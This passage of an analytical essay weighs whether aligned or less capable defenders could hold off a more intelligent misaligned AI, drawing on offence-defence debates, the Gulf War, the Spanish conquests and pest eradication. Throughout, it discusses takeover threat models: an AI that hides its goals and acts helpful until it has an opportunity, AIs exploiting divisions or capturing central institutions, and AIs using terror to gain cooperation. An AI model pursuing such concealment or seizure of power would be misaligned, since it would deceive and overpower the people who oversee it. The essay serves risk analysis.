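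Barak gives several reasons to think the ratio is manageable. He expects large attacks to be disproportionately difficult, because it is much harder to kill a thousand people in one terrorist attack than in many small ones. He pictures the damage from an attack as an S-shaped curve that flattens out well before everybody is dead. He also doubts that attackers are mainly short of intelligence. He thinks more intelligence would have helped the defenders most at Pearl Harbor, on 11 September and on 7 October, and that the attackers might have called off their attacks if they had predicted the results better.

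The last argument is clever, but it concerns attackers who misjudged their interests. A superintelligence would presumably launch only the attacks that served its goals, and those might be the ones to worry about. A critic in the comments pointed out that terrorists may kill few people at a time because killing more wouldn't help their cause, in which case the low death tolls wouldn't be evidence of how hard it is to kill more.

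The same critic thought that about 50 experts, if nobody stopped them, could create a biological threat that would kill most of humanity. Barak answered that defence doesn't require an infinite ratio of defenders to attackers, and that 5,000 experts preparing defences would have a good chance against 50 planning attacks, a ratio of 100 to 1. The critic replied that the required ratio could be well over 100 for some period of technological development, because nobody had a clear account of how a full defence would work. Another participant doubted that 50 experts could create such a threat.

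They also disagreed about how much harder it gets to kill a larger share of people. Barak guessed that killing 99 percent would be at least ten times harder than killing 90 percent. The reply put it at about twice as hard, and added that an attacker doesn't need to kill everyone. Suppose an AI starts with 0.1 percent of the world's resources and destroys 99.95 percent of what its enemies have. It then has about twice as much as all of them together, and can outgrow them from there. Barak conceded that surviving an attack that killed 90 percent of people wasn't very reassuring. He said he was not an expert in biology and wasn't sure that intelligence was what either side lacked.

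The two sides were closer than this suggests. The critic who worried most about biology also thought that humans might win a war against a rogue AI substantially more capable than them. He or she guessed that, with the most advanced technology, defence would not be at much of a disadvantage. But the defences might be extremely expensive, such as housing everyone in sealed buildings like the laboratories used for the most dangerous germs.

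Some outside evidence supports the pessimists about biology. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports that Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation concluded in August 2025 that biology currently favours the attacker. That conclusion gives the direction of the imbalance but doesn't settle whether the ratio is 2 or 200, and there is no agreed method for working that out. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* notes that informed people still argue about the theory of offence and defence after decades of scholarship, and warns that quick intuitions about the balance between humanity and an unaligned AI are probably imprecise in ways that are hard to see.

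One reason is that the ratio can change as both sides grow. Imagine a system with 1,000 weaknesses, of which the defenders find and repair 500 at random while the attacker finds 10. About 5 of the attacker's 10 will still work. If both sides double their efforts, the defenders repair all 1,000 and none of the attacker's will work. If the system instead has a million weaknesses, nearly all of the attacker's 10 will work at first, and nearly 20 will work after both sides double their efforts. Barak is right that intelligence amplifies both attack and defence, but whether equal amplification helps the defenders depends on how many ways there are to attack.

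### Many dangers and little time

Another critic under the post put little weight on any single ratio, and argued that superintelligent AIs would produce about a century of technological progress in five years, including many lethal technologies, and that the aligned AIs would fail to defend against at least one of them. If the defenders have a 95 percent chance of handling each of ten technologies, and the outcomes are independent, their chance of handling all ten is only about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it is about 90 percent.

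These calculations probably overstate the danger somewhat, because a defender that can stop nine attacks can probably stop the tenth. They still show why it isn't enough to argue that the typical technology is defensible.

Barak objected that his critic was treating the ratio as infinite. The critic denied it and gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth 200 years ago. Stopping it would have taken finite resources, but more than the people of 1825 could have assembled in a few years. For some technologies, the only workable defence might be to stop anyone from using them, perhaps through mass surveillance. Barak repeated that he was claiming only that people should be able to hold off misaligned AIs if those AIs were completely dominated, and that he wasn't guaranteeing it.

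Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general version of this worry: once technology reaches a certain level, civilisation will be devastated by default. Barak rejects it. He expects aligned superintelligences, if they are dominant, to discover each dangerous technology first, leaving time to prepare. He also thinks Bostrom underestimated governments, which showed during the COVID-19 pandemic that they could quickly impose harsh restrictions. A commenter replied that the restrictions worked only because the disease wasn't deadlier, and that they used up political goodwill governments may need next time.

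Discovering a danger first is also less useful if defenders are slow to act on it, as another example in Barak's post shows. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, which lets people check that nobody has altered it. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5 by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. The defenders had enough intelligence to find the problem, and adding more AIs that find problems wouldn't necessarily have made them act faster.

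Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence will confer and the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI goes rogue. If he is right, the defenders will have to deal with malicious people as well as misaligned AIs. Some of those people may have AIs as good as the defenders', and a high offence–defence ratio would be dangerous even with no gap in intelligence.

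### Who would have more

Barak's whole argument depends on the aligned AIs having much more total intelligence. One commenter agreed that this would probably be enough if many countries and companies developed superintelligence in parallel and most of the AIs were aligned at any given time, but expected neither condition to hold. The commenter thought power over AI was likely to be much more concentrated. The commenter also argued that misaligned AIs are easier to build than aligned ones, so companies that took care over alignment would be slower, and the most powerful AI at any moment would tend to be misaligned.

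Barak disagreed about the speed. He said alignment makes an AI more useful, so companies have a financial reason to spend more on it. This is plausible for an AI that ignores instructions or makes things up, because customers notice, but much less plausible for an AI that hides its goals. Several people objected that such an AI would try to be as helpful as possible until it had a good opportunity to stop, which means the market would reward the company that built it.

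If most of the world's AIs are copies of a few models, many of them may become misaligned at the same time. North Korea's neighbours don't all become rogue states at once, but a hidden flaw in an alignment method may affect every AI aligned by that method. Misaligned AIs would then control a large part of the compute that Barak counts as defence. Differences in how companies train their models would limit this risk.

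A lead can disappear quickly, too. Suppose the defenders start with 100 times the attacker's resources and double them every three months, while the attacker doubles its own every month. The attacker catches up in about ten months. Both sides can grow exponentially, but the defenders have to obey the law and persuade people to accept the factories and data centres, and the attacker doesn't. The defenders would need to find the attacker early, while their lead was still large.

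### Copying the attacker's plan

In a 2019 post called *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described another way resources might be decisive. Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. Humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and have every group copy whatever plan the AI uses to gain influence. Together, the groups should end up with about 99 percent of the influence, and they could do better still by cooperating against the AI.

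The name comes from game theory. In some games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could use it instead. These proofs show that a good strategy exists without showing what it is, so a player who has read the proof may still lose to a better player. Christiano's assumption has a similar limit when the sides differ in intelligence. The defenders can copy a plan only if they notice it in time, understand it and are able to carry it out.

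Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and the most relevant to unequal ability is a failure to solve alignment. If people can't build aligned AIs that think as well as unaligned ones, the unaligned AIs have an advantage that people can't copy. Some of the other exceptions don't depend on ability. For instance, an AI can threaten to kill humans, who may have no equivalent threat because the AI's existence is less fragile than theirs. So the assumption is a reason to expect the richer side to win when it can think about as well as its opponent, but it doesn't cover a defender who is less intelligent.

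*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that aligned AIs can protect humanity indefinitely only if they have roughly all the capabilities of the misaligned AIs they defend against. Security services, like terrorists, need people who can win a gunfight. Hackers and the professionals who keep them out have to understand the same operating systems, which is why a hacker who changes sides can be so useful. Even a war between an army and guerrillas includes many small fights in which both sides need the same skills, such as marksmanship.

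The post ends with the claim that we can't build weak AI to defend against strong AI. This doesn't follow from its thesis, which is about the kinds of capability each side needs and explicitly allows the defender to have them at a lower level. A locksmith has to know about picking locks, but doesn't need to be as good at it as the best burglar. To rule out a less intelligent defender, one would have to show that defence needs at least the same *level* of skill. The post contains no argument for this, and it describes its own case as not well worked out.

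The thesis is right that Barak's total doesn't show whether the defenders lack a capability altogether. If they do, they are in the position of the searcher whose p is zero, and adding compute to AIs that can't understand a certain branch of physics will not help them find weapons based on it. The main exception is a defence that works against a whole category of attacks at once. The post's example is software mathematically proven to lack certain kinds of flaw, whose makers don't have to imagine each attack separately.

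Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applied a similar idea to physical defences in his 2025 response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objected that the scenario's leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, sensors and germ-killing lamps by then.

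This argument addresses unequal ability more directly than Barak's does, because the second-strongest AI only has to be good enough at an easier job and doesn't have to match the strongest one at anything. An air filter that can catch an airborne germ also works the same way however clever the germ's designer was. But someone has to install the filters before the attack, and a more intelligent attacker will know they are there and can look for another way in.

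## Wars in which skill and knowledge were unequal: Iraq in 1991 and the Spanish conquests

A more intelligent attacker looks for whatever the defenders have forgotten or done badly. No human war can show how well a superintelligence would do this. The closest parallels in military history to a gap in intelligence are wars in which one side was far better trained than the other, or knew far more about the kind of fight it was in.

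### Why so few Coalition soldiers died in 1991

In early 1991 a Coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. It sent 795,000 troops and lost 240 of them, fewer than one in 3,000. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), that was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of Coalition losses had been too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

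Military theorists who emphasised technology and those who emphasised training both thought the 1991 war had proved them right, according to the Dupuy Institute, which studies data on past battles. Biddle found evidence against both. The US Marines attacked mostly in tanks from the 1960s, without the Army's new armour or heat-detecting sights, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. Better technology also wasn't enough to win mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where units with the newest tanks almost always lost to a very skilful resident force that imitated Iraq's Soviet-made equipment.

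Better training alone doesn't explain the result either. Israel in 1967 and Britain against Italy in 1941 may well have had as large an advantage in skill, but they lost soldiers at no less than ten times the Coalition's rate.

Many Iraqi conscripts surrendered at the border, but the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, and some of the regular armoured divisions fought back. Their crews probably used at least 600 tanks in the fighting. One explanation for the Coalition's victory is that new weapons made mistakes far more dangerous, the Iraqis made a great many of them, and the Coalition's troops were skilled enough to exploit them.

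### One battle fought eight ways

On 26 February 1991, part of an American cavalry regiment was advancing through a sandstorm when it met a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles and attacked a larger force in prepared positions. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. One unit of 21 vehicles hit 69 Iraqi vehicles in about 40 minutes.

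The Iraqis had made two mistakes that mattered a lot:

- They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. American shells went straight through the sand, and the piles were the only landmarks in a flat desert.
- Their lookouts sent no warning. Weeks of bombing had taught the crews to stay out of their tanks and run for shelter when they heard explosions, so the Americans found many tanks empty. A captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off.

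Researchers had reconstructed the battle minute by minute, which made it possible to fight it again on a computer with some of the conditions changed. These are the runs that Biddle reports:

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | All | 2 |
| No warning | All | 5 |
| Poor positions | All | About 2 |
| Neither | All | Almost 50 |
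| Both | All except heat-detecting sights | 16 |
| Poor positions | All except heat-detecting sights | 39 |
| Both | All except the sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Both | All except a tight formation | More than 25 |

Correcting only one mistake barely reduced Iraqi losses, but when both were corrected the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles. This is because the Americans' heat-detecting sights let them see much farther through the sandstorm than the Iraqis could, but could not detect a tank hidden below ground. A tank in a proper position stays below ground until its own commander spots a target, so the Americans would have had to come close before they could shoot at it. Either mistake was enough to let the Americans destroy the Iraqis with few losses of their own.

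The effects of skill and technology also don't simply add together. When the Iraqis made both mistakes, the Americans lost 2 vehicles with the sights and 16 without them, a difference of 14. When the Iraqis had working lookouts, the losses were 2 and 39, a difference of 37. If skill and technology made separate contributions, the two differences would be about the same. Biddle concludes that each magnifies the effect of the other, and he calls technology a wedge that drives skilled and unskilled armies apart.

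This is a problem for the formula in the opening section, which gave intelligence a fixed weight, b, whatever weapons the two sides had. If skill in war is any guide to intelligence, a better version would be

ln(odds that the defender wins) = a·ln(R) + (b + k·T)·ln(C)

where T is how advanced the weapons are and k is how much each step in technology adds to the importance of ability. The simulations don't give a value for k, because they measured American losses and not the odds of winning. But if k is positive, a defender that is half as able as its attacker will do worse as weapons improve, even if both sides get the improved weapons.

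That last point has some support beyond the algebra. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, suspects that the result would have been quite similar if the Iraqis had had American equipment and used it as badly as they used their own. Giving a defender AI the same tools as the attacker may therefore not be enough. Still, one war is weak evidence for a general law, and Biddle allows that future weapons might change the dynamics of battle.

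The run in which the Iraqis made neither mistake seems encouraging for a less intelligent defender. Soldiers can dig deeper holes, and a commander can assume that an attack has begun when a lookout fails to report on time, without outthinking the enemy. If defenders could beat a more capable attacker by following a checklist, the attacker's intelligence would matter much less.

But the simulated Iraqi crews were as good as American ones in every other respect. They shot straight, kept their vehicles working and coordinated their fire, which the real Iraqis did not. According to a footnote in the 1996 article, the Guard would have needed sweeping reforms to come close to this. So the run shows what happens when two equally skilled armies have unequal weapons. A less skilled army that had only learned to dig and post lookouts would presumably have done worse.

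The American units also followed the same routes in every run, however good the defences were. An officer who had fought in the battle said he would have used the same plan. That is believable for the first few minutes, but an attacker that was losing most of its vehicles would surely try another plan, and a more intelligent attacker would think of one sooner.

### Would either advantage have been enough?

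The political scientist Daryl Press argued that the outcome was overdetermined, meaning that either better skill or better technology would have been enough. As Biddle describes it, Press drew his evidence from two battles. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. At Wadi Al Batin, Iraqi tanks fired on American M1 tanks from close range but did little damage, which suggested that technology was enough.

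Biddle replied that Press had changed the question from why the loss rate was the lowest in history to why the victory was one-sided, and there had been many one-sided victories. He also disputed both examples. The Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which normally leads to fewer deaths than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored only four to eleven hits, so they were a poor example of a skilled army. Even with so few hits, they destroyed four M1s.

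Other critics thought the bombing had made the Iraqis incompetent. He replied that they had fought about as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air.

He is more convincing than Press about the loss rate. But in a contest with a misaligned AI, people would care much more about who won than about the winner's losses, and on that question Press may well be right. The Coalition was far richer than Iraq and would very probably have won with worse tanks or worse crews. Even the simulated loss of almost 50 vehicles was a setback for only part of one regiment, with much larger forces coming up behind it. The Gulf War therefore shows that skill can greatly change how much the winner loses, but not that skill can overcome a large material disadvantage.

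### Three small armies

That requires wars in which the more capable side had fewer resources. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three from the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, the takeover scenario that Buterin criticised.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him. He then marched back to the coast, defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the capital in the summer of 1520, killing many of his men. He returned with a huge army of local allies and took the city in 1521.

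Francisco Pizarro invaded the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He arranged a peaceful meeting with the emperor, Atahualpa, then ambushed him and took him hostage. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months, killed him, and then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital.

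Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports from states that were far richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannons than he did. He took Goa and Malacca, failed to take Aden in 1513, and later secured Hormuz. The failure at Aden left the Red Sea route open, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513.

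Coincidence is unlikely to explain why three such conquerors came from one small corner of Europe within a few decades, and it is also unlikely that all three were military geniuses. Kokotajlo thinks that technology was part of the explanation, but he doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spanish did. He suggests that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the Europeans had acquired through practice. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

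He concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region even if it has a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place when it arrives, is busy with internal feuds, and has technology and cunning only somewhat better than its enemies'. He was arguing against people who thought an AI would have to be more powerful than the rest of the world combined to take over.

If he is right, the conquests are an even stronger warning than the guerrilla victories about a misaligned AI with few resources, because Cortés won by being better than his enemies at something. A less intelligent defender with fewer resources would be as materially weak as the conquistadors but would lack their advantages.

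The three cases are all successes, however. The original post claims that the conquistadors had few failures, but its author later guessed that there were between one and two failures of similar size for every success. Juan Ponce de León, for instance, died after local people attacked the colony he was trying to found in Florida in 1521. A success rate of between a third and a half is still alarming, because a society that can survive one clever attacker may not survive several. At that rate, five independent expeditions would all fail only 3 to 13 percent of the time.

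### How much better were they?

Some military historians say the conquistadors' weapons and tactics were thousands of years ahead of those in the Americas. If so, the conquests of Mexico and Peru don't show that a slight edge is enough to win. Steel blades, cavalry and disciplined close formations were old in Europe and Asia, but the Aztecs and Incas had none of them. A Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages over them.

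Kokotajlo largely conceded this, but said he had meant that the advantage looked small on paper. Both armies were mostly men on foot with shields and hand weapons, so someone comparing them in advance would have badly underestimated the difference.

His example was an AI that takes over North Korea and uses it as a base to conquer the world. Many people expect that the United States and China would crush it, because for the first few years its drones, rockets and sensors would be only somewhat better than theirs. He thinks these people are making the same mistake as our imaginary observer in 1519, and that "somewhat better" equipment could decide battles. Barak, by contrast, used North Korea as an example of a rogue that everyone else could contain.

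The evidence from Iraq supports part of this. Sights that let troops see farther through a sandstorm would not have looked revolutionary on paper, yet in some simulated battles they made a difference of more than 30 vehicles, but only when the defenders left themselves exposed. Better drones would probably help an AI-run North Korea much more against armies that made mistakes than against armies that didn't. North Korea would also be fighting far richer countries that knew a good deal about it, whereas the Aztecs knew almost nothing about Spain.

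### Disease

The main objection to the argument is that the Spanish won mostly because of disease. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other infections to which Indigenous Americans had no immunity, and by common estimates these killed about 90 percent of the population. Critics of the post said that the real lesson for AI was about pandemics, and that the cunning of a few Spaniards mattered little.

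Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso, whose enemies had long lived with the same infections. He also argued that even a 90 percent loss would leave a huge imbalance. An empire 10,000 times as strong as its invaders would still be 1,000 times as strong after losing 90 percent of its strength.

The critics thought this was far too simple. A society that loses nine people in ten also loses its generals, officials and farmers. Nobody knows who is in charge, and the survivors are hungry, grieving or sick. If an empire that loses 90 percent of its people can no longer coordinate, and so loses 99.9 percent of its power, the imbalance of 10,000 to 1 falls to 10 to 1, which leaves much less for cunning to explain.

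Much of this dispute mistakenly applied the 90 percent fall in population to Cortés's campaign. That fall took a century or more and many epidemics. The first outbreak in central Mexico, which struck during the campaign, killed roughly a quarter to a half of the population, by most estimates. Losses of that size could easily disrupt an army, so the critics' point about coordination still holds.

Cortés had won several battles against much larger armies, allied with Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs, and held the emperor Moctezuma captive for months before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520. The disease had come to Mexico that year with the Spanish force sent to arrest him. By the time it reached the city, the Aztecs had driven him out and he had lost hundreds of men. Cunning and steel weapons had got him into Tenochtitlan without any help from smallpox, but they weren't enough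 to keep him there. The successful siege came after the epidemic had killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, and many of the city's defenders.

In Peru the epidemic, probably of smallpox, struck before the Spanish invaded. In the 1520s it killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and two of his other sons fought a civil war over the succession. One of them, Atahualpa, had only just won when Pizarro arrived. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby when Pizarro captured him, so the Inca state still existed. But Pizarro would have found it much harder to recruit Inca factions if they hadn't just fought each other.

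The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that disease, divisions among the native peoples and Spanish steel together explain most of the outcome, and that the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. If so, it makes little sense to divide credit for the victory between smallpox and cunning, just as it made little sense to divide the credit for 73 Easting.

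Kokotajlo responded to his critics by adding "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion, but withdrew this qualification after reading three history books. The evidence from Mexico and Peru suggests that he should have kept it. The qualified claim would still be worrying, because disruption is common and a misaligned AI might be able to cause a crisis or wait for one.

### Whose victory was it?

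At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of the winning army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in numbers. In Peru, too, peoples such as the Cañari and the Huanca fought against the Incas for reasons of their own.

So the winning side in Mexico was no longer very weak materially, and 500 Spaniards did not conquer an empire by themselves. Most of the soldiers on the winning side were Tlaxcalans and others who resented Aztec rule, and from their point of view they were using a few foreigners to defeat an old enemy.

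The Spanish conquest of Mexico is less reassuring about AI. Cortés arrived with a small force and within about two years led a coalition large enough to destroy the Aztec Empire, the strongest state in the region. The Spaniards then broke their treaties with their allies and took control. An AI could do something similar without robots or an army. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and machines. The side with advisers wins, and the advisers somehow end up in charge.

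He also asks why a clever local ruler didn't play the Spaniards off against each other, since they were divided as well. He gives some of the credit to the Spaniards' cunning but more to other things, including that they were presumably united in the ways that mattered. The Spaniards also had an important advantage in knowledge, because they had seen what happened in the Caribbean after earlier conquests, while the Tlaxcalans had no way of knowing how many more Spaniards would come.

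*Cortes AI Risk and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* applies this history to a world with several rival groups of AIs. A group that waits will grow stronger, but another group may strike first and seize the easiest resources to take. A group with human allies might therefore decide to attack early. The post also suggests that AIs that needed human cooperation might use torture to get it, since Cortés relied heavily on terror to win people over. The arrival of a rival Spanish force in Mexico gave Cortés more soldiers, which gives some reason to doubt the common view that competition between AIs would protect humans.

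More recent writing on AI risk often stresses that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in foresight than any conquistador had. It also treats Peru as a warning about central control. By capturing one man, Pizarro could use the Inca state's own chain of command against it, so he didn't have to defeat it piece by piece. An AI that gained control of a few important institutions or computer systems might be able to do the same.

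The Maya had no single emperor to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. Their land was also difficult to fight in and had little gold, so we can't attribute their long resistance entirely to the lack of a centre. Still, a less intelligent defender could spread out control in advance, without having to guess how the attacker would try to seize it.

Defenders can also learn from other people's defeats. In a comment on his own post, Kokotajlo contrasts the Aztecs with Japan in 1853, when an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry came to force the country to open its ports. Japan's technology was far behind, but its government had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese visitors. The Dutch had warned it that Perry was coming, and Japan's ruler stayed well away from him. Japan had to accept unfavourable treaties, but it kept its independence and soon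 modernised.

He doesn't claim that this knowledge was the main reason, and thinks Japanese unity or milder American aims may have mattered more. But it didn't take exceptional intelligence to keep the ruler away from armed visitors after hearing what had happened to Moctezuma and Atahualpa. A less intelligent AI could also benefit from such warnings, though they would be of little use against a trick nobody had tried before.

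## Humans against animals

Every war described so far had humans on both sides. To find contests in which one side was far more intelligent, we have to look at what people have done to other animals. AISafety.info argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because we are smarter, even though they are physically stronger. We would defeat all the world's chimpanzees if they banded together against us, even if there were as many of them as of us.

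The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a version of this the gorilla problem. According to the You On AI Field Guide's article *Stuart Russell*, the ancestors of gorillas and humans parted ten million years ago, the human branch became more intelligent, and the gorillas' entire future now depends on human choices. The worry is that humans will be in the same position if they build machines more intelligent than themselves.

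The war against the chimpanzees is imaginary, though few people would expect the chimpanzees to win. Humans' real attempts to defeat animals have had more mixed results.

### The Emu War

In 1932 about 20,000 emus arrived in the Campion district of Western Australia after their breeding season and ate and trampled the wheat. Farmers there, many of them veterans of the First World War, asked the government for machine guns. The defence minister sent Major Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition.

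On the first day, farmers tried to herd emus into an ambush, but the birds split into small groups and ran. Two days later, more than 1,000 emus walked towards the gunners' hiding place near a dam. The gun jammed after killing 12, and the rest scattered. Meredith then mounted a gun on a truck, which couldn't keep up with the birds and shook so much that the gunner couldn't fire.

After a week the soldiers had fired 2,500 rounds and killed between 50 and 500 emus, according to differing estimates. The minister withdrew them, then sent them back a few days later. When the operation ended in December, Meredith claimed 986 confirmed kills with 9,860 rounds. These figures are a little suspicious because they work out to exactly ten rounds per bird. He also claimed that exactly 2,500 more emus had died of their wounds. Even if all this is true, more than 80 percent of the emus survived.

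The army that people usually say lost to birds consisted of three men. The emus had no plan, but they fled danger in different directions, which made each kill cost more than the government was willing to pay. A local newspaper later argued that the guns had saved what remained of the wheat.

The government refused later requests for soldiers and relied on the bounties it had paid for dead emus since 1923. People claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934, about 58 times Meredith's confirmed kills in roughly five times as long. The bounty hunters didn't understand emus any better than Meredith did, but there were many more hunters, and the payments gave them a reason to continue.

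Emus are still common on the Australian mainland, but those of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island died out in the nineteenth century, after Europeans arrived. The island birds had much less space in which to escape, and nobody has suggested that they were less intelligent than the mainland birds.

### Rats on islands

Ships have carried rats, cats and goats to islands all over the world, where they eat the native wildlife or destroy its habitat. Conservationists try to kill every invader on an island. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) compiled 1,550 such attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019 and reported that 88 percent succeeded.

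That figure leaves out 167 cases in which the animals later returned. If we count those as failures, the success rate is about 78 percent overall and 72 percent for rats. Spatz and colleagues note that people under-report failures, so the real rates are probably lower still.

Rats are hard to poison because they learn to avoid food that makes them ill. The poisons conservationists commonly use stop blood from clotting and take several days to work, so a rat doesn't connect its illness with the bait. This method works on practically any rat that eats enough, so people don't have to outwit each animal individually.

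One surviving pregnant female can restart a rat population, so killing nearly all the rats on an island isn't enough to eradicate them. In an experiment published in 2005, New Zealand ecologists released a single rat on a 9.5-hectare island and tried to catch it. The rat evaded them for 18 weeks, during which it swam 400 metres to another island.

Island size matters for the same reason, and half of the successful rat eradications were on islands of about 10 hectares or less. Across all species, the success rate was lower on inhabited islands, at 82 percent. Spatz and colleagues say that large size and human inhabitants both make a project much more complex and can raise the risk of failure. Mice were the hardest mammals to remove, with a success rate of 73 percent. They are no cleverer than rats, but they travel less, so a smaller gap in the bait can leave some alive.

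### Sterile flies

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. The larvae eat living flesh and can kill a cow within ten days. Ranchers could treat the wounds of their own cattle but not those of every deer the fly infested.

In 1937 two American government scientists, Edward Knipling and Raymond Bushland, discussed a different approach. Female screwworms generally mate only once. If a female mates with a sterile male, her eggs don't hatch. So people could breed huge numbers of flies in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and drop them from planes.

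The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose there are W wild males and S sterile ones, they compete equally well for females, and the wild population would grow by a factor of r in each generation if people left it alone. A fraction W/(W + S) of the matings are fertile, so the number of wild males in the next generation is

r × W × W/(W + S)

The wild population shrinks whenever the number of sterile males, S, is more than (r − 1) times the number of wild males, W, where r is the population's normal growth factor per generation. With a million wild males, fivefold growth and 9 million sterile males released in every generation, the number of wild males falls to 500,000, then to about 130,000, 9,500 and 50, and then to zero. Hunting gets harder as the survivors become scarce, but sterile males get more effective, because the factory keeps producing the same number while fewer wild males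 compete with them.

Under the same formula, the number of wild males would have grown despite the releases if it had started above 2.25 million.

In 1954, releases of sterile flies cleared the island of Curaçao of screwworm in less than six months, according to *Screwworm control and eradication in the southern United States of America*, a history by Novy, a US Department of Agriculture official. By 1959 the method had cleared the southeastern United States, using more than 50 million flies a week. In the southwest, reported cases fell from 51,592 in 1962 to 395 in 1964 and stayed fairly low for most of the decade.

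After a warm winter, there were 95,626 cases in 1972. The factory could not produce enough sterile flies to outnumber those coming from Mexico. Ranchers had also cut back on the workers who inspected their cattle, because screwworms seemed to be under control. The United States and Mexico built a second factory, and the last American case of that era was in August 1982. By the late 1990s, the campaign had pushed the fly back to southern Panama.

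Releasing sterile males was only part of what eradicated the screwworm in North America. Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias (2019), in *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*, estimate that the releases were only about 1.7 percent effective on average. They found that the previous year's temperature and rainfall predicted the number of cases in the southwestern United States, but the number of sterile flies did not. They do credit the releases with eradication in the tropics, where there was no cold weather to help. Baumhover, in *A Personal Account of Screwworm Eradication*, adds that ranchers had to keep finding and treating wounds, since sterile insects alone would not readily have been enough.

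Even so, the flies had no way to counter the method. A female screwworm has no concept of sterility, and no fly could have known about a factory in Texas, let alone attacked it. This is the clearest real example of one side using a plan the other side couldn't conceive of.

A population can sometimes counter a method that none of its members understands. When Australia released the myxoma virus against its rabbits in 1950, the virus killed most of them. The survivors included rabbits with some natural resistance, which they passed on, and the population partly recovered. But this kind of evolution needs survivors, and it takes many generations and enormous losses.

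### The return of the screwworm

Regular releases of sterile flies in Panama kept the screwworm in South America for more than two decades, until it spread north in 2023. Frias, Guerrero-Sanchez and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Of cattle and humans*, blame cattle trafficking, along with weaker monitoring and supply problems during the COVID-19 pandemic. By October 2026, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 infested animals and 2,850 infested people, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*.

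Officials confirmed on 3 June 2026 that the fly had reached the United States, after finding it in a three-week-old calf in Texas. There were only four new cases in August, and the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said she wasn't concerned about the pace of the response. By 12 November the total was 128, according to *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations across Texas* (Kite, 2026). On 1 December the fly was still spreading and there weren't enough sterile flies, according to *Screwworm spreads across the Southwest as sterile fly shortage complicates response* (Davies, 2026).

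The old American factories that made sterile flies had closed, but the screwworms had not become any smarter. Rollins said in June that the one remaining plant made 100 million sterile flies a week, when the job needed 400 to 500 million. In KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*, Dave Taylor, an entomologist who worked on the original programme, blamed the closures partly on overconfidence.

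So humans can know exactly how to beat an opponent, have done it before, and still lose ground because they stopped paying for it.

### What decided these contests

People won when they removed animals faster than the animals could breed, reached every one and kept others from moving in. Islands make all three easier. On the mainland, emus and screwworms could return from places where nobody was fighting them.

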